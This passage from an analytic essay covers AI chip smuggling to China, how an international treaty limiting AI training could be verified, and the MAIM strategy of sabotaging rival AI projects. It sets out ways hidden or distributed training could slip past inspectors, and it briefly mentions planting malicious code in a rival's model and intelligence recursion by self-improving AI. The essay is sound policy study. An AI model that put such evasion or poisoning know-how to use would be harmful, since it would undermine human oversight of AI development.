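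Exporters did not need a licence for Malaysia or Singapore when some of these shipments left the United States, so honest-looking paperwork was enough to ship the chips. The November rule gives BIS a chance to question a buyer before the chips leave. This is much better than counting the chips in a warehouse afterwards, if BIS has enough staff to read the applications.

### How many chips get through

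Estimates of chip smuggling are rough because nobody can sample a black market at random. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports of particular deals and other scattered evidence, and had to guess how much smuggling went unreported.

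The *Financial Times* concluded in July 2025, from sales contracts and company filings, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months. If a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, that is 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year at that rate. At the same price, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment would contain nearly 13,000 chips. If the allegation is true, one group moved more chips in a few weeks of 2025 than the lowest estimate for all of 2024.

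BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025 and roughly 600 staff, who also handle exports of other goods, from machine tools to chemicals. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. Grunewald and Fist noted that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice the agency's annual budget.

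### What a smuggler risks

These figures allow a crude estimate of how much of the smuggling has led to charges. Suppose smugglers moved 140,000 chips a year for three years at $40,000 each, worth about $17 billion in total. The Super Micro, Lui and Houston cases together cover about $1 billion if only the $510 million from Super Micro is counted, and about $3 billion if the full $2.5 billion is. Prosecutors would then have brought charges over 6 to 18 percent of the trade. If smugglers moved 300,000 chips a year, the share falls to between 3 and 8 percent.

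The *Financial Times* found that Chinese buyers paid about 50 percent more than American ones for a server with eight B200s. Suppose an organiser diverts $100 million worth of servers and keeps $10 million of the markup after paying everyone else. If convicted, the organiser would lose the $10 million and spend several years in prison, and would pay another $10 million to avoid prison. The table compares this organiser with a bigger one and a warehouse worker. All the gains and losses are assumptions.

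| | Gain | Loss if convicted | Chance of conviction that makes it not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | $10 million | $20 million | 50% |
| Bigger organiser | $50 million | $60 million | 83% |
| Warehouse worker | $50,000 | $1.05 million | 5% |

At an 18 percent chance of conviction, the first organiser still expects to gain $10 million − 0.18 × $20 million = $6.4 million. The warehouse worker should refuse the job even if the chance of conviction is only 6 percent. Profit grows with the size of the scheme but the prison term hardly does, so the people with the most to gain are the hardest to deter.

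The real odds could be better or worse for the smuggler. An indictment may not lead to a conviction, and an organiser who stays in China or another country that will not extradite them has little to fear from an American court. But investigations take years, so prosecutors may yet charge people over shipments that now look successful. Losing a career also matters more to a wealthy executive than to a professional smuggler.

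Manufacturers have more to lose than a broker. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale and cut it off from American exports. Manufacturers know who ordered each server, but they make money on every sale, so they lack the independence of the third parties who made Danish wage reports so reliable. Nash reports that in late November federal investigators were looking into whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

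### Chips that report their location

A location check would let BIS or the manufacturer look for missing chips without visiting a warehouse. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

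distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. It cannot be in China, since even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip look nearer by relaying its messages, because relaying only adds delay.

A slow answer is much weaker evidence, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. The method is too coarse near borders, since Hong Kong and Shenzhen are next to each other and chips in Vietnam may be close to China. It also cannot identify remote users, so a Chinese developer could rent a chip in Malaysia that passes the location check. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer from a different machine.

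A chip without power cannot respond to a location check. The buyer in the Super Micro case was supposedly storing its servers, which would have explained why their chips failed to respond. Location checks would therefore need a rule that owners connect their chips periodically. Inspectors would still have to visit owners who didn't, but they would know which warehouses to visit first.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, have pushed for mandatory checks. Researchers who study smuggling mostly support the checks because they are cheap and could work on many existing chips through a software update. A treaty that limited AI training could use similar checks.

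Nvidia has developed optional location software for its customers, but it opposes building in ways to disable chips remotely, which it says hackers could exploit. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied against the defence bill's chip provisions in general in 2026. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a way to track or disable it. A location requirement could cost Nvidia lawful sales if foreign buyers come to distrust American chips, although they have few alternatives as good.

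### Effects on Chinese developers

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower partly because the company had used less compute in training than leading American companies. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

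These companies might exaggerate the shortage to excuse a weak result or win government help. But Lin and DeepSeek had commercial reasons to look strong, and their complaints fit what other companies did. Chinese developers would hardly pay a 50 percent premium for smuggled servers, or rent data centres across Southeast Asia, if they could get all the chips they wanted at home.

The chip shortage has not kept Chinese developers far behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese developers had stocks of older chips and found ways to train models more cheaply. They could also learn from published American research and the output of American models.

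The controls probably limit the quality of a company's best model less than they limit how many models it can train and how many people can use them. A developer with one-tenth of the compute can concentrate it on one training run, but then has little left for experiments or customers. This would make the controls more useful for slowing China's use of AI across its economy and armed forces than for preventing one dangerous model, since a developer needs to succeed only once to build it.

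### Whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent and given Chinese rivals the motivation and government support to improve faster. On this view, when Nvidia is barred from selling a chip, Huawei sells one instead and uses the money to design better chips. Chinese programmers also learn to write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The United States would then lose both the sales and the ability to threaten to stop them. Huang has a large financial interest in this argument, but it could still be right.

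Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and has kept supporting them whether American rules were loose or strict. In 2025 it told data centres with state funding to use domestic chips, and discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after the United States allowed its sale. So more American sales might not take many orders from Huawei, which can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

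Manufacturing seems to be the harder problem for Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5 percent of Nvidia's, and would fall to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia's output was growing faster.

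Some of Huawei's output also came from a failure to enforce the rules. TSMC made many processors for a Chinese firm, Sophgo, and analysts later found matching processors in Huawei's AI chips. TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024 and told the American government. In January 2025, BIS responded by presuming that advanced chips from unapproved designers were for AI data centres unless the factory could show otherwise. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption. Without such checks on factories, Huawei could have kept getting processors that Chinese factories struggled to make.

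The reply to Huang is strongest for the next few years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, some of them former ASML staff, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could produce the necessary light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If China succeeds and can also make enough high-bandwidth memory, American export licences will matter much less. The controls would still have gained the United States several years, but they may also have helped create a Chinese chip industry that it could no longer influence.

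## Checking a limit on AI training

American export controls restrict China but leave American companies free to train whatever they like. An agreement to limit AI training would bind both countries, and each would want to check that the other was complying. Inspectors would mostly check chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. They want governments to prevent its creation until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades.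 They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. But the draft contains exact numbers, so it is a good test of what inspectors could check, whatever one thinks of the forecast.

### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and keep records. The main limits concern the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

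| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approved methods, and with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The treaty would ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train a model that existed when the treaty took effect. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training a new model with that many. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

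Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and very few individuals own that much computing power. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and would then update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and would count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

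The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to a registered site. A factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Checking declared data centres

Companies could still run models they had already trained, which is called inference, so inspectors at a registered site would have to tell inference from training. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data with each other during training than during inference. If inspectors insisted on slow cables between groups of chips, the site could serve customers but not train a large model. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

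*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways to check how a country uses its chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. It argues that each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a country that defeated one could still be caught by the others.

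One technical check is to repeat some of the computation. The owner of the chips records what they computed in each period. Inspectors pick periods at random, rerun the computation on another machine, and compare the results. If 5 percent of the records are false, 60 checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one.

An owner could leave a secret job out of the record. To catch that, inspectors would have to measure the site's total computing and compare it with the total for the declared jobs. If the measurements at a site with 100,000 H100s are uncertain by even 1 percent, the owner could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which is enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty accounting for plutonium at large reprocessing plants.

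### Checks that reveal less

Closer inspection exposes more of a company's secrets. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the company's code, its data and a copy of the partly trained model. Arms control has long had this conflict between transparency and security, but it is worse for AI in one respect, because inspectors who copy a model's weights have the model itself, whereas they can count missiles without acquiring any.

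Engineers have proposed using a small computing cluster to check the data from the cable taps and sensors. Both countries would examine the cluster and then physically secure it so that neither could tamper with it. Inspectors would learn only whether the site had kept the rules. Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable even to the machine's operator. A more secure version could produce a trustworthy record of what a chip had run without exposing the model.

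*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests something similar for code. An AI system would read everything a company's programmers write and report to inspectors only what is relevant to the treaty, such as a new training algorithm in a program. Inspectors would need to know that it had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

These designs require trust in a device instead of an inspector. The host fears that a cable tap will leak its secrets, and the inspecting country fears that the host has tampered with the tap. Both also have to worry about the tap's manufacturer.

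None of these checks is ready for use between rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that countries could get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand secret cheating by a government. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

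Until then the draft relies on simpler precautions. Inspectors would read code and data at the owner's site and could not take storage devices away. Sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. This would make the treaty easier for generals to accept, but inspectors would check military sites less closely, and those are probably where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

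### Accounting for chips

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and examined which parts would still work if a violation needed fewer and fewer chips. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants such agreements. They expect inspectors could keep control of registered sites and newly made chips even under a very strict limit. In the worst case, governments could cut the power to a site or halt production at the few factories involved. Efforts to find chips that someone has already hidden would fail first.

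Sales records are a good place to start, since even a secret government project probably bought its chips from the usual suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or to owners nobody had identified. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these could also be traced with more work, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to trace.

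An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

Inspectors could also account for nearly all the chips and still miss enough to break the treaty's limit. If they accounted for 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be missing. If those were as fast as H100s and someone gathered them in one place, a training run on them could pass the limit in under four hours. To be sure that nobody had even 1,000 uncounted chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99 percent.

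The search gets easier with time if no new chips escape monitoring, because inspectors would be looking for a fixed stock and AI chips usually last only a few years. However, Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a country expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

### Finding hidden sites

A data centre's most recognisable feature from above is its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet they fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

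A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with the type of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

The table lists these signs alongside the time each site would need to reach 10²⁴ operations. The times are calculated assuming that the chips work with 16-bit numbers and achieve 40 percent of their top speed, a realistic rate for training.

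| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Unusually heavy cooling for the size of building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kW | 290 days | None that distinguish it |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are very few, and intelligence agencies may well do better with sharper images and other sources. But the 10-megawatt figure assumes that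 nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

Electricity records can narrow the search for a large site. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock, but inspectors could visit many of them. A steady load of 100 kilowatts is far more common. If a million businesses in a country had a similar load and a screening test wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent buildings to visit. The draft treaty allows 20 short-notice inspections per country per year, so foreign inspectors would need 50 years. The country's own police could go faster if its government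 wanted them to.

The shipping container is therefore the hard case. One H100 can do about 989 × 10¹² operations per second, so 100 of them at 40 percent utilisation do

100 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

and reach the limit in

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, which reduces the time to 117 days. Either way, someone could finish a banned training run within a year in a box that looks like any other from the outside.

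Their timetable for registering chips seems to take this into account. Authorities would start monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. On their faster assumptions, sites of those sizes would need about 1.2 days, 12 days, 117 days and two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so authorities would start monitoring each kind of site at about the time it could finish a banned run. Detection would be timely, but with almost no margin. The timetable also seems to conflict with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to register everything.

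A model trained in a container with 2024 methods would be somewhat weaker than DeepSeek's V3, and so not very impressive by today's standards. But methods improve, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about four years at the slow rate, or in just over one year at the fast rate.

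Detection can support a limit on training that needs 10,000 chips or more in one place. A much stricter limit depends on keeping people from getting even 100 unregistered chips, which is capability denial. Inspectors would still be needed, but mostly at factories, warehouses and registered sites, because they could not count on spotting a container once someone had filled it with unregistered chips.

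### Training spread over small sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips must exchange a lot of data. Newer methods need far less communication. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could exceed the draft's limit by spreading the work over sites too small to register.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to the draft in response. Registration now depends on the chips' total memory as well as their speed, which makes large runs of this kind more expensive and forces the developer to use several times as many sites. Each extra site means more purchases to explain and more technicians who might talk. Rahman therefore rates chip tracking and whistleblower programmes among the most useful countermeasures. Monitoring internet traffic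 would help little, because the traffic is easy to disguise. MIRI thinks such a network is highly unlikely to stay secret, but this is more convincing for a huge project than for one that barely exceeds the limit.

People outside MIRI share the concern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep improving. It also reports the view of Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Mueller's argument goes too far for now, since advanced AI still depends on specialized chips from a few suppliers. It would be much stronger if consumer hardware were enough, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis.

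### Checking a ban on research

The draft also bans some research, because better methods would gradually make any fixed limit on compute ineffective. The ban covers work on better AI chips, on ways to spread training beyond monitored sites, and on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

Such a ban is harder to check than a limit on training, because ideas aren't physical and may take very little equipment to develop. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

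Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If most large clusters are registered, inspectors can check the code people want to run there for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still invent a new method, but it would have trouble using it on a large scale.

Inspectors can also watch people. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work, much as Western governments in the 1990s tried to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. They could also station auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at power plants since 1978. Scher lists 28 measures in all, including lie detectors, which are too unreliable to prove anything but might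 suggest whom to investigate.

Scher has the most confidence in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect secret projects. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher suggests they could also be paid, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes. The commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

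How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret. If each of 200 people has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With 20 people, it is about 18 percent. The real chance could be much lower, because a government would choose people for their loyalty and might threaten their relatives. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against large projects, which are also the easiest to find by other means.

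AI systems could replace many of these people. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not clearly good enough at research to threaten the treaty, which is one reason they would let companies keep running them. Less than a year later, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. An AI system doing research needs no salary and probably won't defect. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once models can do this research, inspectors would have to control how people use them even at small sites, which is a much bigger job than checking for large training runs.

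A research ban also carries risks that a chip register does not. A government could use interviews, searches and monitoring software to harass scientists it disliked, and a badly written rule could stop harmless work. Scher acknowledges both risks.

### What would follow a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection and leave the response to others, but the draft treaty sets one out. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The treaty's Executive Council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities involved. A country that took such action would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the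 other members would agree not to treat the action as aggression.

The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself, or even a short-notice inspection on its own territory. Unlike Baruch in 1946, Scher and colleagues keep the veto, which makes the treaty easier for both countries to sign but leaves the council nearly useless against the two countries that matter most. The draft works around the veto by letting any member take Protective Actions on credible evidence without the council's permission. In practice, the United States and China would each have to rely on their own intelligence and their own willingness to act against the other.

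Five days is quick for diplomacy, but a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in three. Confiscating the chips afterwards would not remove the model. Barnett points out that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone, so a response after training has finished cannot reliably undo the gain.

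It is also unclear whom the threat would deter. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to build it, but those who believed it would give them lasting control over their rivals might accept almost any sanction to get it. Scher and colleagues included military action partly with these leaders in mind. Barnett thinks governments frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably also enforce the treaty against others. That is plausible when a small country breaks the rules, but it is harder to believe that either superpower would bomb the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons.

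The draft has much less detail on individuals. It requires each country to punish banned research severely enough to deter it, but leaves the penalties to national law. Scher thinks these could include prison, and guesses that criminalising the work would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure Scher calls speculative. The estimate also depends on governments enforcing the law against their own scientists, which a government running a secret project would not do.

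A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and the machines for making more chips. Scher and colleagues know that a determined government might refuse, as North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the NPT. One remedy they mention but leave out of the draft is to build switches into registered clusters so that each superpower could permanently disable the other's chips. Neither would then need believable threats to restrain the other, because it could disable the chips itself. But each would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

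## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Rival governments could also restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that frightened them enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state gives up a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to notice the project and sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and now leads Meta's work on AI.

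The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A country that built superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and the AI might kill people everywhere if it didn't. Rivals would fear both outcomes, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before it is finished.

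*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will tend to threaten sabotage against rival AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and it also urges governments to make the standoff safer. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether the paper is arguing for a prediction or a policy.

### From spying to an attack

A state first has to know what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find out, because AI companies guard their secrets poorly and the biggest data centres are hard to hide.

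The state then has to judge whether the project has become dangerous. The main proposed warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human researchers and design their own successors. Hendrycks has said that a recursion would probably take months, leaving time to disrupt it.

A state could start by having a hacker or a blackmailed employee quietly spoil a rival's training run, so that the model turns out worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the mildest attack gives the rival a chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds harsher options, including frequent assassinations of leading researchers and nuclear explosions high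 above the United States, which would destroy electronics across the country.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep an attack from growing into a war. Governments could tell each other in advance what they would attack and how. They could build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival became alarmed. Eventually, they could let inspectors check which data centres run only ordinary consumer services.

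### Sabotage in the model

The inequality for broken arms treaties already lets a response take away the violator's gain, but sabotage may fail. If m is the chance that it really does stop the project, a bid for dominance is worthwhile when

(1 − d·r·m)·s·B − C − d·r·L > 0

where L is whatever else the state loses, such as ruined hardware. Take B = 100, s = 0.8 and C = 10 as before, and suppose at first that L is zero. The bid stops being worthwhile once d·r·m exceeds 1 − 10/80, or 87.5 percent. Suppose rivals have a 95 percent chance of spotting the project, a 95 percent chance of deciding to attack it, and a 95 percent chance of stopping it. Together that makes 0.95³ ≈ 86 percent, which is not quite enough to deter. If the prize is worth ten times as much, d·r·m has to exceed 98.75 percent.

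But a state that goes ahead despite an 86 percent chance of sabotage has only a 0.8 × 0.14 ≈ 11 percent chance of success. Even though deterrence has failed, the sabotage will probably stop the state from getting what it wanted. A sanction cannot do this, since it leaves the violator with whatever it gained. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal partly on these grounds. Even a rival that refuses to be deterred would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research.

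This reasoning depends on a high m, and there are good reasons to doubt that m is high. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies of the model along the way, so they can return to the last good one. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis has also taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. War games are weak evidence about real governments. If sabotage does mostly cause delay, it can stop a bid for dominance only when the delay lasts long enough for somebody else to catch up.

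If sabotage cannot take away the prize, a state that wants to deter its rival has to raise L by threatening things other than the AI project. In the example, 80 percent at each of the three steps is enough once L is raised to 50. Abecassis thinks such a threat would be far more dangerous, because it turns a limited attack on one project into something much closer to general war.

### Why terrorists are treated differently

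Hendrycks and colleagues pair MAIM with a second policy of keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists. MAIM is meant to limit what states intend to do, while the second policy limits what terrorists can do. Snyder drew a similar distinction between an enemy's intentions and its capability.

A terrorist group may have no territory or industry to threaten, and some of its members may welcome death. But it cannot design its own chips or train a leading model, so a government can deny it most of what it needs by withholding chips and leading models. Threats are useful against a superpower because it has a great deal to lose, but it can build or steal much of what others withhold. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a company could secure its systems against a superpower's spies.

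Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because MAIM works better if China can see what they are doing and has an alternative to missiles. That requires security good enough to stop a terrorist group but weak enough to let in Chinese intelligence. This may be possible, since Chinese intelligence is far more capable, but a government that steals a model may guard it badly or pass it on.

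### Would anyone see it in time?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the fullest account of how hard it is to see a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to see. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. Development is also spread over many companies and sites. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the spying itself may cause a crisis.

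Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. The United States might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack. The second mistake could be the more common one if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is making such a bid, that spies would notice a real one 90 percent of the time, and that they would raise a false alarm in 5 percent of other years. Then

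0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 percent

of alarms would be real, and a government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections, which would improve everyone's information. Abecassis finds the argument about inspections circular, because a state cannot use a threat to obtain inspections if it needs those inspections to make the threat credible.

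Fear and bad intelligence would exist even without a policy of attacking on suspicion, but such a policy makes each misjudgement more dangerous. How much this objection matters depends mostly on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Spies would have a fair chance of noticing the process if it took a year in a few enormous data centres, but almost no chance of stopping it if it took two weeks.

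### A line that nobody can point to

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development offers a moment to act as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country could add a little computing power and automation each month, and no single month's increase would justify an attack. Military planners call this salami slicing. The process may already be under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AI coding agents have become so important to AI engineering that we are arguably seeing the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

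Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and is probably more careful as a result. If talking failed, the rival would learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

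These comparisons help less than they seem to. Everyone already regards blacking out a country or flying a fighter into its airspace as hostile, so the only doubt is how much the victim will tolerate. Training a better programming model, however, is ordinary business, and the company doing it may not know beforehand what the model will be able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may change, but the objection still applies until they do.

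Abecassis would set the line earlier, at something outsiders can count, such as the factories that make advanced chips or the number of chips in one place. This would fix much of the problem, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines could work if governments first agreed to inspections. But states would then be threatening to attack large data centres before anyone had built anything dangerous in them, and they would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. The proposal would also much more closely resemble the treaties that limit training.

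### Spreading out and digging in

A state that expects sabotage can put its data centres underground or divide the work among many sites. A hidden site with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents might go undetected. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

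Hendrycks and Khoja think this underrates how exposed AI projects are. The leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and they rely on a fragile supply chain. Protecting all of it would take years and slow the project, and the construction would warn rivals. Delaney adds that China would not have to destroy anything if it could plant malicious code in an American model, or just claim that it had. American generals might then refuse to trust the model with a weapon.

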